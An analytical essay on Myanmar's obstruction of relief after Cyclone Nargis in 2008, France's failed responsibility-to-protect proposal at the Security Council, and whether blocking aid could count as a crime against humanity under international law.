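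The government opened the delta only partly. In early June it accused the UN and foreign agencies of departing from "normal procedures" and in effect required officials to accompany every foreigner in the delta. "They're changing the goal posts," the World Food Programme's local director told The New York Times. The authorities had also begun to evict survivors from camps and send them back to villages where some no longer had homes. Two years later, Human Rights Watch judged that access to the delta had improved greatly by Myanmar's standards but was far below international standards, and that the improvement had not spread to the rest of the country.

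### The Post-Nargis Joint Assessment

The Tripartite Core Group decided on 31 May to assess what the storm had done and what the survivors needed. One part of the assessment estimated damage and lost income, mostly from ministry records that the team checked against field visits and other data. The other part was a survey of villages between 10 and 19 June.

About 250 people went to 291 villages in the 30 worst-affected townships. Because nobody had reliable population figures, the survey's designers laid a grid of 15-kilometre squares over the map and chose the village or villages nearest the centre of each square. This gave small, remote places the same chance of selection as large ones. In each village the teams planned to interview ten households and six people with local knowledge, such as a teacher or health worker, and to hold three group discussions. Clerks entered the answers twice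 to catch mistakes.

The survey's organisers acknowledged that the teams could not choose households in the same way everywhere, that some villagers were reluctant to answer, and that the lack of population data made it hard to generalise. They also reported that the authorities had not restricted where the teams went, but the authorities were themselves among the organisers. Some villagers may also have been afraid to complain under a military dictatorship.

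The teams found that about 55 percent of households had food for one day or less, and that roughly half had received food from relief organisations. The storm had damaged nearly three-quarters of health facilities in the affected townships. Most households reported recent illness, mainly colds, fever and diarrhoea, while only 8 percent reported injuries. Disease monitoring had found no outbreaks. Women accounted for 61 percent of the dead. Cumberland reports that many could not cling to trees for as long as men could, and that others died trying to save their children.

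### Deaths caused by the delay

In May, senior officials expected the delay to cause a huge number of deaths. The American head of UNICEF feared that the aftermath could be "more lethal than the storm itself", and Ban warned of disease that could "dwarf today's crisis". By mid-June it was fairly clear that no second wave of deaths had come.

Doctors and aid workers returning from the delta told The New York Times that they had seen no starvation and no widespread disease. MSF had treated 30,000 people in six weeks, mostly for flesh wounds, diarrhoea and respiratory infections. Frank Smithuis, who ran its mission in Myanmar, said, "You were dead or you were in O.K. shape." The British medical charity Merlin cancelled plans to send surgeons because so few people needed them. Shari Villarosa, the senior American diplomat in the country, also doubted that the delay in aid had caused many deaths.

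Similarly, UNICEF assessed hard-to-reach villages outside Bogale and found no deaths after the cyclone in any of them, according to an Associated Press report of 5 June reproduced in Facts and Details' *After Cyclone Nargis*. Later that month, UN agencies and private relief groups agreed that the second wave had not happened, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Myanmar survivors avoid second wave of cyclone disaster* reports. The government went further and announced that the joint survey had found no deaths from lack of assistance, though this result was preliminary.

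Several things kept survivors alive. The surge drowned people but, unlike an earthquake, left relatively few survivors with serious injuries. People ate coconuts, fish and rotten rice. Burmese volunteers, monks and businesses drove truckloads of food, water and clothing into the delta, and local staff of the foreign agencies were already there. Two disaster researchers in London, Ben Ramalingam and John Mitchell, concluded that some agencies "may well have overreacted" in predicting epidemics.

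But the evidence is weakest for the weeks that matter most, before late May, when foreign experts were shut out of the delta and so there was little independent monitoring of deaths. The joint survey asked households about illness in the previous 15 days, so even its earliest interviews covered only the period from about 26 May, after the deal with Than Shwe. Someone who survived the surge but died of thirst or an infected wound on 6 May could easily have been counted in the official toll as killed by the storm or as missing. A thousand such deaths would be less than 1 percent of the total, and none of these studies would reliably have detected them.

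The delay therefore probably killed some people, but far fewer than the storm had, and nobody knows how many. It also left hundreds of thousands hungry and without shelter for weeks longer than necessary. Governments knew none of this on 7 May, when France took the matter to the Security Council. They had to decide what to do while UN officials were predicting a second catastrophe.

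## The French proposal of May 2008 and why states rejected it

France at first sought access through ordinary diplomacy. In an exchange in the lower house of parliament, published by the Assemblée nationale as *Birmanie* on 7 May, Bernard Kouchner told deputies that Myanmar was refusing entry and that France and the UN were pressing it to open up. He did not mention the responsibility to protect. He had released 200,000 euros for French relief organisations, and when the opposition jeered at the sum, he replied that any more would go to the generals and not to the victims.

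On 7 May Kouchner said France was finding out at the UN whether it could "implement the responsibility to protect", since food, boats and relief teams were already in the area. He wanted a resolution that would authorise the delivery of aid and impose it on the Burmese government. According to The Economist's *The UN and humanitarian intervention*, he added that French boats and helicopters could reach the disaster area in half an hour. As Junk points out, Kouchner based his case on what the government had done since the storm rather than on the storm itself. But he did not explain what the Security Council would authorise or who would carry it out.

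Jean-Maurice Ripert, France's ambassador to the UN, said that France "could send men" because its navy would soon be off the coast. He also told a journalist that France knew the doctrine well, having invented it with Kouchner in 1988. *De la mythologie française du droit d'ingérence à la responsabilité de protéger* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2012) calls this claim a national myth. ICISS had no French member, and it chose its new term to replace the right to interfere. Ramesh Thakur, an ICISS commissioner, wrote on 8 May that "humanitarian warriors" like Kouchner had so damaged the idea of humanitarian intervention that the commission had to rephrase it. Many governments had accepted the doctrine in 2005 despite fearing that it was the old right of intervention under a new name, and a French minister was now describing it that way.

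### What France asked the Security Council to do

France's formal requests were far more modest than Kouchner's words. On 7 May it asked for a briefing by John Holmes, the UN's relief chief. The United States and Britain agreed, but other members objected, and the Council granted the request only later. Lee (2008) reports in *"Responsibility to Protect" Does Not Apply to Myanmar* that Ripert's deputy said on 12 May that France might "introduce a text" the next day.

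Accounts of this text differ. In a second exchange, which the Assemblée nationale published on 14 May, Kouchner told deputies that France had submitted a preliminary draft resolution and that China, Russia and South Africa had refused to support it. On the same day, Security Council Report said it was unclear whether France would present a draft. It understood that the text under discussion might appeal for aid and urge Myanmar to set up a way to coordinate that aid. France probably showed a draft to other members informally and gave up after seeing their response.

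According to Junk, France eventually proposed only a presidential statement calling on Myanmar to allow unhindered access. Such a statement is not binding, but all fifteen Council members have to accept it because the president reads it out on their behalf, and France could not get them all to agree.

Kouchner had little support at home either. President Sarkozy never publicly backed him, and a French foreign ministry official told Junk that this was Kouchner's own cause and lacked wider support among politicians, diplomats or the public. Axel Poniatowski, the deputy from Sarkozy's party whose question Kouchner was answering in the second exchange, had ruled out intervention by force, saying it always ends in fiasco.

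### Whether the doctrine covered the cyclone

John Sawers, Britain's ambassador to the UN, objected on 8 May that the 2005 agreement was about the four crimes "rather than government responses to natural disasters". Edward Luck, the UN Secretary-General's special adviser on the doctrine, called the French idea a "misapplication". He said that his knowledge of events in Myanmar was limited and that he was speaking of the situation "at this point", but he told Lee that member states had not agreed to apply the doctrine to anything beyond the four crimes.

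Some of the doctrine's own campaigners agreed with Sawers and Luck. In *The Responsibility to Protect and Its Application* (2008), the World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy wrote that the generals' use of forced labour and child soldiers, and the rape of women from ethnic minorities, fell within the four crimes. But it concluded that the 2005 text did not let the Council act on "neglect and obstruction", and that it would be hard to prove the government intended a crime while it was accepting some aid.

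Several supporters of the French proposal avoided this objection by misdescribing the commitment. The Brookings article *The United Nations Can Save Burma* described it as a promise to step in wherever a government "cannot or will not" protect its people. Hannah Ruth Chia's *Crisis in Myanmar and the Responsibility to Protect* (RSIS, 2008) quoted the basic principle of the 2001 ICISS report as if states had adopted it in 2005. Both versions omit the four crimes, which were the subject of the dispute.

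Lloyd Axworthy, who had launched ICISS, made a better argument on 13 May. He wrote that there is "no moral difference" between killing an innocent person with a machete or a rifle and letting one starve, or die of cholera, when a proper international response could have prevented it. This is hard to dispute from the victim's side, since someone who dies of thirst because soldiers turned back a boat has lost as much as someone the soldiers shot. The argument would apply equally to deaths caused by an AI system, because the cause of death is irrelevant to it.

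But Axworthy's argument shows only that outsiders have as strong a reason to help, not that the same means will work. Troops can sometimes stop a militia by standing between it and its victims. They cannot easily feed two million people scattered across a delta without local staff and boats, or while the national army opposes them. The government's guilt may also differ. Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, suggested in Bajoria (2008), *The Dilemma of Humanitarian Intervention*, that a government that blocks aid may seem less culpable than one that makes war on its people, because its crime is one of omission. Axworthy's argument is a good reason for states to widen their commitment, but it is not evidence that they had already done so.

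The European Parliament also sided with France. It called the crisis a natural disaster that had become a man-made one and declared that, in line with the responsibility to protect, a nation's sovereignty cannot override its people's fundamental rights. It asked Britain, which held the Security Council's presidency in May, to put Myanmar on the agenda.

### Whether the cyclone threatened international peace

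China, Russia and South Africa argued that Myanmar posed no threat to international peace and so was outside the Council's mandate. Bajoria quotes the Chinese ambassador, Liu Zhenmin, as saying, "The current issue of Myanmar is a natural disaster." China thought other parts of the UN might take up the issue.

A Chinese representative also compared Myanmar's response to the cyclone with France's response to the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people in France, and pointed out that nobody had invoked the responsibility to protect then. States had not yet adopted the doctrine in 2003, but the comparison is still a good argument against the view that a high death toll and an inadequate government are enough to justify intervention, because France had both. It fails against Kouchner's actual complaint, since France had not kept foreign doctors waiting for visas while people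 died.

The objection was legally weak. The Charter leaves the Council free to decide what threatens the peace, and the Council had treated humanitarian crises as threats before, including in Rwanda in 1994. It had also commented on Myanmar's internal affairs. On 2 May, before news of the cyclone reached it, the Council issued a presidential statement calling for a credible referendum in Myanmar. Myanmar's ambassador described the statement as "highly objectionable". The Council could presumably discuss Myanmar's treatment of cyclone survivors as well.

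The objection was stronger politically, because other governments had also refused foreign aid. India did so after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and again after the Kashmir earthquake of 2005. The Indian scholar Pratap Bhanu Mehta attributed the second refusal to India's wish to be seen as an emerging power. India would have had reason to worry if refusing aid could lead to intervention. China chose to accept foreign help after an earthquake struck Sichuan on 12 May 2008, and it wanted Myanmar to keep the same freedom to choose.

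China was willing to accept outside pressure on Myanmar's government as long as nobody used the doctrine or the Council to apply it. Junk notes that China criticised Myanmar in public for the first time in this period and helped with the diplomacy.

### Whether the region should lead

Indonesia and Vietnam, then elected members of the Council, wanted Myanmar's neighbours to handle the crisis, as did Thailand and Singapore. Indonesia's view carried weight because the country generally supported the responsibility to protect. Its delegation told the Council that there were "other better forums" and that it did not want to give a political spin to a technical problem.

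For most of May, events supported the critics of this position. Heru Prasetyo, an Indonesian official who had worked on the recovery from the 2004 tsunami, tried to send donors' help through his country's foreign ministry, but found that not even Indonesia could get its aid or doctors into Myanmar, according to *Compassion in Action* (Marr, 2010), ASEAN's own history of the relief effort. Chia wrote on 15 May that ASEAN had been largely silent and had failed to change Myanmar in its eleven years as a member. The same day, in Burma Campaign UK's *China Blocking UN Responsibility To Protect Action For Burma* (2008), the campaigner Mark Farmaner said that any hope of Council action was "dead" and called on governments with ships off the coast to act on their own.

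Four days later, ASEAN's foreign ministers reached the agreement that led to the opening of the delta. George Yeo, Singapore's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, told journalists that forcing aid on Myanmar would "only lead to more suffering", according to his ministry's *Special ASEAN Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2008). He also promised that there would be no "uncontrolled entry of foreign personnel", so the agreement kept the generals' main condition. Indonesia and Vietnam were right about who could persuade Myanmar, though nobody could have been sure of that on 7 May.

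### Whether invoking the doctrine would politicise relief

Holmes had to negotiate with the generals, and he disliked the French proposal from the start. On 7 May he doubted that invading Myanmar would be "a very sensible option" or would help the people the UN was trying to reach. The next day, Cafébabel reports, he said he did not think conflict would bring help more quickly. He thought talk of the doctrine was needlessly confrontational and could undermine the UN's main argument to the government. British and German diplomats stressed that humanitarian aid is neutral and does not rely on force. Douglas Alexander, Britain's international development minister, called a public debate about the doctrine incendiary.

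Liu also asked for relief "without politicizing this issue". Junk observes that this argument suited both those reluctant to put any pressure on the generals and those who wanted aid to arrive faster. But the generals had themselves made relief political by holding a referendum during the emergency and keeping foreigners out of the delta until the vote was over.

Most Western governments compromised by loudly demanding access without invoking the doctrine. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for decisive action by the UN, and in her government only the development minister, Heidemarie Wieczorek-Zeul, seems to have invoked the doctrine. Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, wanted the world to use "all possible means" to get aid through. Kevin Rudd, the Australian prime minister, said, "Forget politics." The American defence secretary, Robert Gates, accused Myanmar of "criminal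 neglect". The American ambassador to the UN said that a government has a "responsibility to protect its own people" but did not ask the Council to act on it.

Many diplomats also wanted to protect the fragile 2005 agreement. According to The Economist, Cuba, Egypt, Russia, Algeria and Myanmar were leading an effort to obstruct Luck's appointment, and he had no salary, real title or UN office. Luck told Lee that his appointment letter set his pay at one dollar a year. In remarks to *Le Monde* quoted by Jeangène Vilmer, Luck later accused Kouchner of misusing the doctrine to make headlines and of doing "considerable damage" inside the UN. Security Council Report found that many members were seriously concerned that France was trying to widen what they had agreed.

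A doctrine that nobody dares to invoke has little value, and some Western commentators were already asking whether the responsibility to protect was an empty slogan. But Luck had good reason for caution if Evans was right that stretching the doctrine would weaken support for it in cases of mass murder.

### The practical case against forced delivery

Even a lawful operation would have been hard to carry out. Luck gave Lee five reasons why dropping food from aircraft would achieve little:

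- people would struggle over the food and add to the chaos;
- much of the delta was under water;
- food drops would not supply the doctors and relief workers who were missing on the ground;
- crews would have trouble hitting the right places;
- flying in without permission would make the government more suspicious of outsiders.

A landing would have been far more dangerous. David Miliband, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that Myanmar's government had "400,000 troops in uniform". Thomas Weiss, an American political scientist who had worked on the doctrine, supported intervention in principle but said in KPBS's *A Bold Idea* that anyone attempting it "has to be prepared for war fighting". Rachel Davis of the International Peace Institute told Bajoria that the government would respond with its army and that the victims would be worse off while they waited. The writer David Rieff thought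 such interventions could succeed only by changing the regime.

Burmese relief groups had even more to lose. Prospect's *Against gunboat philanthropy* (2008) describes many of them already working in the delta, often with the cooperation of local officials. They would probably have lost that cooperation once foreign troops landed. A landing would almost certainly have failed the ICISS test of reasonable prospects, so the 2001 report would not have supported it, even though the report's threshold for intervention included disasters.

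These are strong arguments against sending helicopters and marines, but they don't apply to the presidential statement that France finally proposed. The Council would not have put anyone in the delta at risk by asking Myanmar to grant visas. The members who refused objected on principle or feared what a first statement might lead to.

### Britain's position and Kouchner's retreat

Sources disagree about where Britain stood. Sawers ruled the doctrine out on 8 May. On 13 May a radio interviewer asked Miliband whether it could apply to natural disasters, and he replied, "It certainly could," according to The Economist. Junk quotes only what Miliband said next, that "all instruments of the UN should be available", and so places him with Sawers among those who wanted to apply pressure without invoking the doctrine. Chia wrote two days after the interview that Britain had "shifted its stance" towards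 forced delivery of aid.

Miliband clearly contradicted Sawers on what the doctrine covers, but it is much less certain that British policy changed. Security Council Report found Prime Minister Gordon Brown sensitive to the need for Myanmar's consent, and Miliband's remark about the size of Myanmar's army hardly suggests he planned to confront it. He may simply not have wanted to rule anything out on the radio.

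Sources also conflict over whether Kouchner withdrew his proposal. On 19 May he published an article in *Le Monde*. According to Business Recorder's *France sees UNSC 'cowardice'* (2008), he acknowledged in the article that the UN had adopted the responsibility to protect with armed conflicts in mind, and that it therefore did not apply to Myanmar. Junk cites the same article as Kouchner's explicit call for forceful intervention.

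Both accounts could be partly right, because Kouchner seems to have changed his legal argument but kept his demand. He turned to General Assembly Resolution 43/131 of 1988, which he had helped to draft, and accused Council members who would not act on it of "cowardice". This was a weaker argument, since the resolution gives nobody a right to enter. He also conceded more than he needed to, since crimes against humanity can occur in peacetime. *France Calls UN "Cowards" Says Junta Guilty of Crimes Against Humanity* (2008) notes that French officials had been warning that the junta was on the verge of such a crime. That was the only argument that could have brought the case under the 2005 text.

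### Whether invoking the doctrine helped

Junk's study is the closest examination of these disputes. He used official documents, earlier research, and interviews with diplomats and scholars, which were mostly anonymous and mostly conducted in 2013. He found that the two prevailing arguments were that the doctrine did not cover the cyclone and that invoking it made relief harder to deliver. Agreement among governments is good evidence for the first argument, because the doctrine's scope depends on what states accept. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because diplomats can agree that a threat backfired and still be wrong.

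Thomas Matussek, then Germany's ambassador to the UN, made the strongest claim to Junk, saying that the French escalation "delayed the delivery of humanitarian aid by several weeks". Haacke, by contrast, doubted that the doctrine applied but argued that invoking it increased the pressure on the generals and "proved crucial in propelling ASEAN" into its role as go-between. Junk treats Haacke's view as marginal.

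The dates do not support Matussek's claim. At a meeting on 5 May, two days before Kouchner spoke, the government told diplomats and UN officials that it would accept only aid channelled through itself. Chris Kaye, the acting UN humanitarian coordinator, asked whether it would let the UN coordinate relief, waive customs duties and speed up visas. According to Marr, Kaye got no answer. Than Shwe agreed to admit foreign aid workers on 23 May, sixteen days after the French proposal. France could have caused a delay of "several weeks" only if the generals had been ready to open the delta almost at once, just before a referendum they were determined to hold. The generals also let in American relief flights and an ASEAN assessment team while the argument over the doctrine was at its height.

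A smaller version of his claim is more believable. Security Council Report judged in mid-May that the French move had strengthened opposition to Council action, so it may have kept Holmes from briefing the Council early and France from getting its presidential statement. Marr writes that the French suggestion and the refusal of aid from the warships "did not inspire mutual trust". But the warships and American talk of dropping aid without permission would have worried the generals whatever Kouchner said, and there is no good way to separate the doctrine's effect from that of the ships.

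Haacke's view has better support than Junk allows. Marr uses participants' recollections to describe the closed meeting of ASEAN foreign ministers on 19 May. The ministers told Myanmar it could accept a relief effort led by the UN, accept one led by ASEAN, or face the pressure alone while others invoked the responsibility to protect and perhaps delivered aid without its permission. Surin Pitsuwan, ASEAN's Secretary-General, recalled that Myanmar "would take the middle option". The threat may also have influenced ASEAN. Chia had warned four days before the meeting that outside powers might bypass the organisation if it did nothing.

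This evidence is limited because ASEAN published Marr's book two years later to celebrate its own success, and because its ministers were under other pressures in the same direction. Mark Malloch Brown, a British minister, had telephoned Surin to tell him how critical the issue was for ASEAN. The World Bank had promised support on 15 May. ASEAN was also trying to establish itself under a new charter. At the meeting, Indonesia's foreign minister asked his Myanmar counterpart what ASEAN meant to Myanmar and what Myanmar meant to ASEAN. Myanmar agreed only after the others assured it that nobody would politicise aid sent through ASEAN.

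The threat was also not very credible by then. China and Russia would have vetoed any resolution, and Yeo publicly rejected forced delivery that same day. It could still have swayed generals who feared an invasion and could see foreign warships near their coast. Kouchner's proposal most likely made the Council less useful but gave ASEAN's ministers something to bargain with. If so, it probably helped a little on balance, but only because ASEAN was there to offer the generals an alternative they could accept.

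Matussek, by contrast, told Junk that Germany had learned from Myanmar to avoid the doctrine's name in some cases, because using it united China, India, Russia and other sceptics in opposition.

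## Whether blocking aid was itself a crime against humanity

A cyclone is not one of the four crimes, as Kouchner's critics said, but a government's treatment of the survivors might be. If it was, the responsibility to protect applied to Myanmar in May 2008 even without a clause on disasters. Ford, the former prosecutor who collected the press reports on the restrictions, ruled out three of the four crimes. The delta had no armed conflict, so no war crime could occur, and he found no evidence that the generals had singled out an ethnic or religious group, as genocide and ethnic cleansing require. That left crimes against humanity, which require a grave act, such as murder, and a wider attack on civilians.

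In *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities*, published in The Guardian on 12 May, Gareth Evans relied on "other inhumane acts", the last category in the Rome Statute's list of crimes against humanity. It covers acts similar to the others on the list that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. This crime does not require deaths, so his argument did not depend on the epidemics that officials were predicting. Evans thought the generals had "at least a prima facie case to answer", meaning that the evidence looked strong enough at first sight to call for a reply. He expected lawyers to argue about it, especially about intent.

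Ten weeks after the cyclone, most of those involved had agreed that the doctrine did not apply. Cohen (2008), in *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect*, disagreed. She argued that a natural disaster had quickly become a human-made one, in which the government committed acts that could well be crimes against humanity, "with many needless deaths resulting". By July the evidence for many needless deaths was poor, and she acknowledged that some people took the absence of epidemics and mass starvation as proof that the doctrine had never applied. She wanted the Security Council to meet, to use the doctrine to rally political and humanitarian action, and to keep the threat of stronger action in the background, but she was not asking for an invasion. One can therefore accept that the generals committed a crime without concluding that anyone should have sent troops.

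Evans and Cohen wrote short commentaries and did not go through the elements of the crime. Ford did.

### How much evidence the doctrine requires

Ford asked what other governments could reasonably have believed in May 2008, which is a different question from what a court would eventually find. Proof beyond reasonable doubt can take years, and the doctrine would be useless if states had to wait for it. He therefore looked at the lower standards that international courts use before a trial:

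- To open an investigation, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court needs a "reasonable basis". Some other courts leave the decision to the prosecutor's discretion.
- To issue an arrest warrant, the Court's judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime.
- To send someone to trial, they need "substantial grounds to believe" it. Several other tribunals require a prima facie case at this stage.

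He thought the standard for sending someone to trial was too high, because the investigation could take too long and a government that keeps out doctors would be unlikely to admit investigators. The first investigation at Cambodia's Khmer Rouge tribunal took about a year. He thought a prosecutor's discretion was too subjective. He chose a test close to the one for arrest warrants, an "objectively reasonable basis to believe" that a crime against humanity has occurred, which would usually rest on a reliable and consistent body of evidence. He thought the newspaper reports and the statements of aid agencies met this test on many points.

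By this test, Evans claimed more than he needed to. The Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research centre in Brisbane, denied even the weaker claim. In its briefing of 16 May, it found no prima facie case that refusing full access triggered the doctrine. Its director, Alex Bellamy, told the University of Queensland (2008) a week later that the government's response was deplorable but that there was "no indication at present" of such crimes. Bellamy defined crimes against humanity as attacks directed against civilians, so he probably did not regard refusing aid as an attack, and more evidence of hunger in the delta would not have settled that disagreement.

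Ford's threshold seems reasonable for the crime, but the 2005 text also requires that the authorities be "manifestly" failing to protect people from it. The word suggests a failure that is plain to see, and a reasonable suspicion may fall short of that. It would also make more sense to require stronger evidence for stronger measures than to use a single threshold for all of them. In May governments had good reason to fear mass death, but by mid-June they knew it had not come. If the Council had demanded visas for doctors because of that fear, the mistake would have done very little harm, but if it had authorised a landing, people would have died because of a wrong forecast.

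### Murder by refusing help

Under the law on crimes against humanity, letting people die can be murder, although several opponents of the French proposal had distinguished between a government that does this and one that kills people. Ford cites judgments from the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda that define murder as a death caused by an act or an omission, provided the accused had the necessary intent. Criminal law ordinarily punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act, but a government's duty towards people on its own territory is not hard to establish.

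The generals' officials also turned back an aircraft, impounded food and stopped private cars at checkpoints. These were acts, so a prosecutor would not need the law of omissions to charge them.

The remaining elements of murder are a death, a causal link and intent. The accused's conduct must have contributed substantially to the death but need not be its only cause. The tribunals accepted either direct intent, which is a deliberate purpose to kill, or indirect intent, which is knowing that death is a probable result and going ahead anyway. Death must be probable, not just possible, so the standard includes something like recklessness but excludes negligence, even gross negligence.

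The generals' motives would not be a defence if they knew that people would probably die. They may have wanted to hide the extent of the disaster, keep foreigners away from the referendum or stay in power.

Ford thought they did know, because hundreds of thousands of people needed help, the world's press was reporting it, and aid was waiting offshore and at airports. He concluded there was a reasonable basis to believe murder as a crime against humanity was taking place. The later news that few people had died would not change this, because a single death can be murder.

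The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on what a few secretive men believed. They said in public that they had the situation under control, and they may have believed it, since their subordinates had every reason to tell them so. But UN officials had warned them repeatedly, and Than Shwe had refused to take the Secretary-General's calls. A court can infer knowledge from such circumstances, and it would probably give little weight to a claim of ignorance from a leader who had avoided being told.

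Newton's *Seeking Justice for Burma* reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Newton, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, was writing in 2008 for Burmese opposition groups that wanted the UN to reject the junta's credentials. He relied on the Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors must prove under the Rome Statute. A note in it treats "killed" as interchangeable with "caused death". Newton inferred that any death one can reasonably trace to a perpetrator's actions is murder. But the note defines only the physical part of the crime. His reading leaves out the mental part, so an official who carelessly sent a relief truck to the wrong town could be guilty of murder if people died as a result.

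### Extermination and other inhumane acts

Extermination is killing on a massive scale, including by depriving people of food and medicine. The tribunals set no minimum number of deaths. In its 2004 judgment on Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, the Yugoslavia tribunal found that the killing of at least 1,669 people was enough, and noted that another court had accepted 733. Ford reasoned that if three-quarters of 2.4 million victims had received no aid after three weeks, observers in May could reasonably have believed that people were dying on this scale.

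He admitted that the June reports made extermination less likely, but nobody can say whether it occurred. The summer's surveys could have missed a thousand deaths in the first three weeks, and a thousand is within the range that the tribunals have called massive. A prosecutor would need to prove those deaths and could not do so from the surveys.

The Rome Statute describes extermination by deprivation as inflicting conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". Newton argued that any blockage of access to food and medicine qualifies, but this leaves out the word "calculated". The generals wanted to control the aid, but there is little sign that they planned for the survivors to die.

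Evans's category of other inhumane acts fits the facts better. It requires serious physical or mental harm, or a serious attack on human dignity, about as grave as the other crimes against humanity. The tribunals accepted indirect intent for this crime too. People who went weeks without food, clean water or shelter were certainly suffering. The government was responsible only for the suffering its restrictions added to what the storm had caused, but that was considerable. The French ships it turned away carried enough food to feed 100,000 people for fifteen days.

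Ford estimated that there were about 1.8 million victims. That is too high because it ignores the help Burmese volunteers gave, but even a tenth of that number would be more than enough for this crime.

The legal doubt is whether denying people food and shelter is an inhumane act by itself. In most of the cases Ford found, the perpetrators had also imprisoned or beaten the victims. He relied on one paragraph of a 2004 appeal judgment against Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer, which lists the deprivation of "adequate food and water" among several acts that are grave enough. The precedent helps Ford, but less than he suggests, because those victims were civilians in detention who had no way to feed themselves. The survivors in the delta could fish, gather coconuts and take rice from a passing monk where soldiers let him through.

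### The failure to warn and other charges

Ford considered the government's other conduct as well, and found only one more charge that the evidence supported.

| Conduct | Possible crime | Ford's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and restricting aid | Murder, extermination, other inhumane acts | Reasonable basis to believe all three |
| Favouring the government's supporters | Persecution | No reliable evidence that it happened regularly |
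| Diverting or selling aid | Murder, other inhumane acts | Some crimes likely, but no proof of a government policy |
| Evicting survivors from camps | Forcible transfer | Elements present, but mostly too late to justify invoking the doctrine |
| Failing to warn of the storm | Murder, extermination | No reasonable basis, because intent was missing |

The evictions began earlier than Ford's account implies. Amnesty International had confirmed more than thirty cases of forced displacement, most of them from late May, when the worst of the emergency was over. But Newton cites an eyewitness who told Amnesty that on 10 May, at the height of the crisis, officials in Yangon cleared displaced people out of schools to use them as polling stations. The clearance was probably too limited to change Ford's view, but it shows a government moving survivors for its own convenience.

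Ford and Newton disagree most about the charge of failing to warn. Newton called it murder and described it as a "knowing and purposeful suppression of information". Indian forecasters had sent their first advisory on 26 April, six days before landfall, but on 2 May the back page of a state newspaper still forecast little more than rain and thunderstorms.

Ford thought the charge had little substance. To prove murder, a prosecutor would have to show that the government knew many people would probably die. Ford found 33 news reports that mentioned the storm on or before 2 May. Some described high winds and rough seas, but none predicted a humanitarian catastrophe. He argued that if the rest of the world did not foresee the catastrophe, one can hardly assume that the generals did.

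This test is imperfect, because the government had forecasts more detailed than anything in the newspapers. But nobody has shown that those forecasts led the generals to expect the surge that drowned most of the victims. Their failure looks like gross negligence, which is not enough for murder.

The failure to warn people about the cyclone may well have killed more of them than the obstruction of aid, but only the obstruction could plausibly be a crime against humanity. The definition depends on what officials knew and chose, so it is less likely to cover carelessness before a disaster than a deliberate refusal of aid afterwards.

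### Whether refusing aid was an attack

These acts are crimes against humanity only if they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, a requirement meant to exclude isolated crimes. The attack need not involve soldiers or weapons. The International Criminal Court and the Rwanda tribunal define it as a course of conduct made up of the listed acts, while the Yugoslavia tribunal and the Special Court for Sierra Leone include "any mistreatment of the civilian population".

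Ford originally planned to argue that a natural disaster with great loss of life is always an attack. He dropped the idea because it was unnecessary and would make bad law. If the cyclone itself had been the attack, a robbery or murder committed in the ruins could have become a crime against humanity.

He argued instead that the refusal of aid was both the underlying crime and the attack. It could be both because an attack consists of the same kind of act committed on a large scale. He considered the attack widespread because of the number of victims. By comparison, the Yugoslavia tribunal had found a widespread attack at Srebrenica, where about 40,000 people were sheltering. He considered it systematic because officials at every level carried out a policy made at the top. Since the leaders had made the policy themselves, they knew of the attack, as the definition requires.

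The argument is weakest on the requirement that the attack be directed against civilians. Under the judgments Ford cites, the civilian population must be the primary object of the attack. He argued that the survivors were the primary object because the government knew they were civilians and knew its restrictions would probably harm them. But a government can know that a policy will hurt people without aiming it at them, and the visa rules and the ban on warships were aimed at foreigners. A government that closes its ports during a famine because it fears invasion is doing something terrible to its people, but they are arguably not the target.

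The treatment of Burmese volunteers supports Ford's side better than the treatment of foreigners does. Fear of a French or American landing might explain why the generals refused helicopters, but not why soldiers confiscated supplies from Burmese citizens driving to the delta. Amnesty found worse cases, which Newton collects. Officials told survivors from the town of Labutta that they would get no food unless they worked, and in Bogale township they made people break rocks for a helicopter pad in return for the World Food Programme's biscuits. In Pathein they offered food to people who joined the army. This conduct was plainly directed at its victims, but Ford's side lacks proof that it happened all over the delta on orders from above.

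### Intent and policy under the Rome Statute

Most of Ford's authorities come from the temporary tribunals. The Rome Statute is stricter in two respects, and it matters because governments usually use its definition of crimes against humanity.

Under the general rule in Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Court's judges at first disagreed about whether awareness of a risk was enough. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that a person who foresees a risk of death and reconciles himself to it has intent. In 2009, another chamber rejected that view in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia. In 2014, the appeals judges in Lubanga's case set the standard for awareness at "virtual certainty". Indirect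 intent, as Ford uses the term, is therefore not enough at this court.

Ford does not discuss Article 30, although one of the judgments he quotes uses almost the same words. A judge who applied it would have to ask whether the generals were aware that deaths were virtually certain. The size of the disaster makes this easier to prove than it sounds. Suppose that going without aid raised each person's risk of dying by only one in ten thousand, and that 500,000 people went without. About fifty deaths would be expected, and if the risks were independent, the chance that nobody died would be effectively zero. The generals could therefore be aware that deaths were virtually certain without knowing who would die, just as someone who throws a grenade into a crowd can be.

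This reasoning supports a charge of murder but not extermination, because a massive number of deaths was never certain. It best supports Evans's charge, because anyone who kept food and shelter from flooded villages for three weeks would have known that great suffering was bound to follow. The World Federalist Movement Institute for Global Policy had thought intent would be hard to show while the government was accepting some aid. That objection is good if intent means a wish to harm, but weaker if knowledge is enough, since letting in a tenth of the food does nothing for those who get none.

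The policy requirement is the greater obstacle. Under Article 7(2)(a), which Newton quotes, the attack must carry out or advance a policy of a state or organisation "to commit such attack". Ford quotes the Statute's definition of an attack but leaves out this clause. The omission is partly excusable, because the Yugoslavia tribunal had held in 2002 that customary law requires no policy. Ford also found that the denial of aid was in fact a policy from the highest level. But the Statute requires a policy to attack civilians, and a policy of controlling aid meets that requirement only if controlling aid was itself the attack. The argument therefore depends again on whether the generals directed their restrictions against the survivors.

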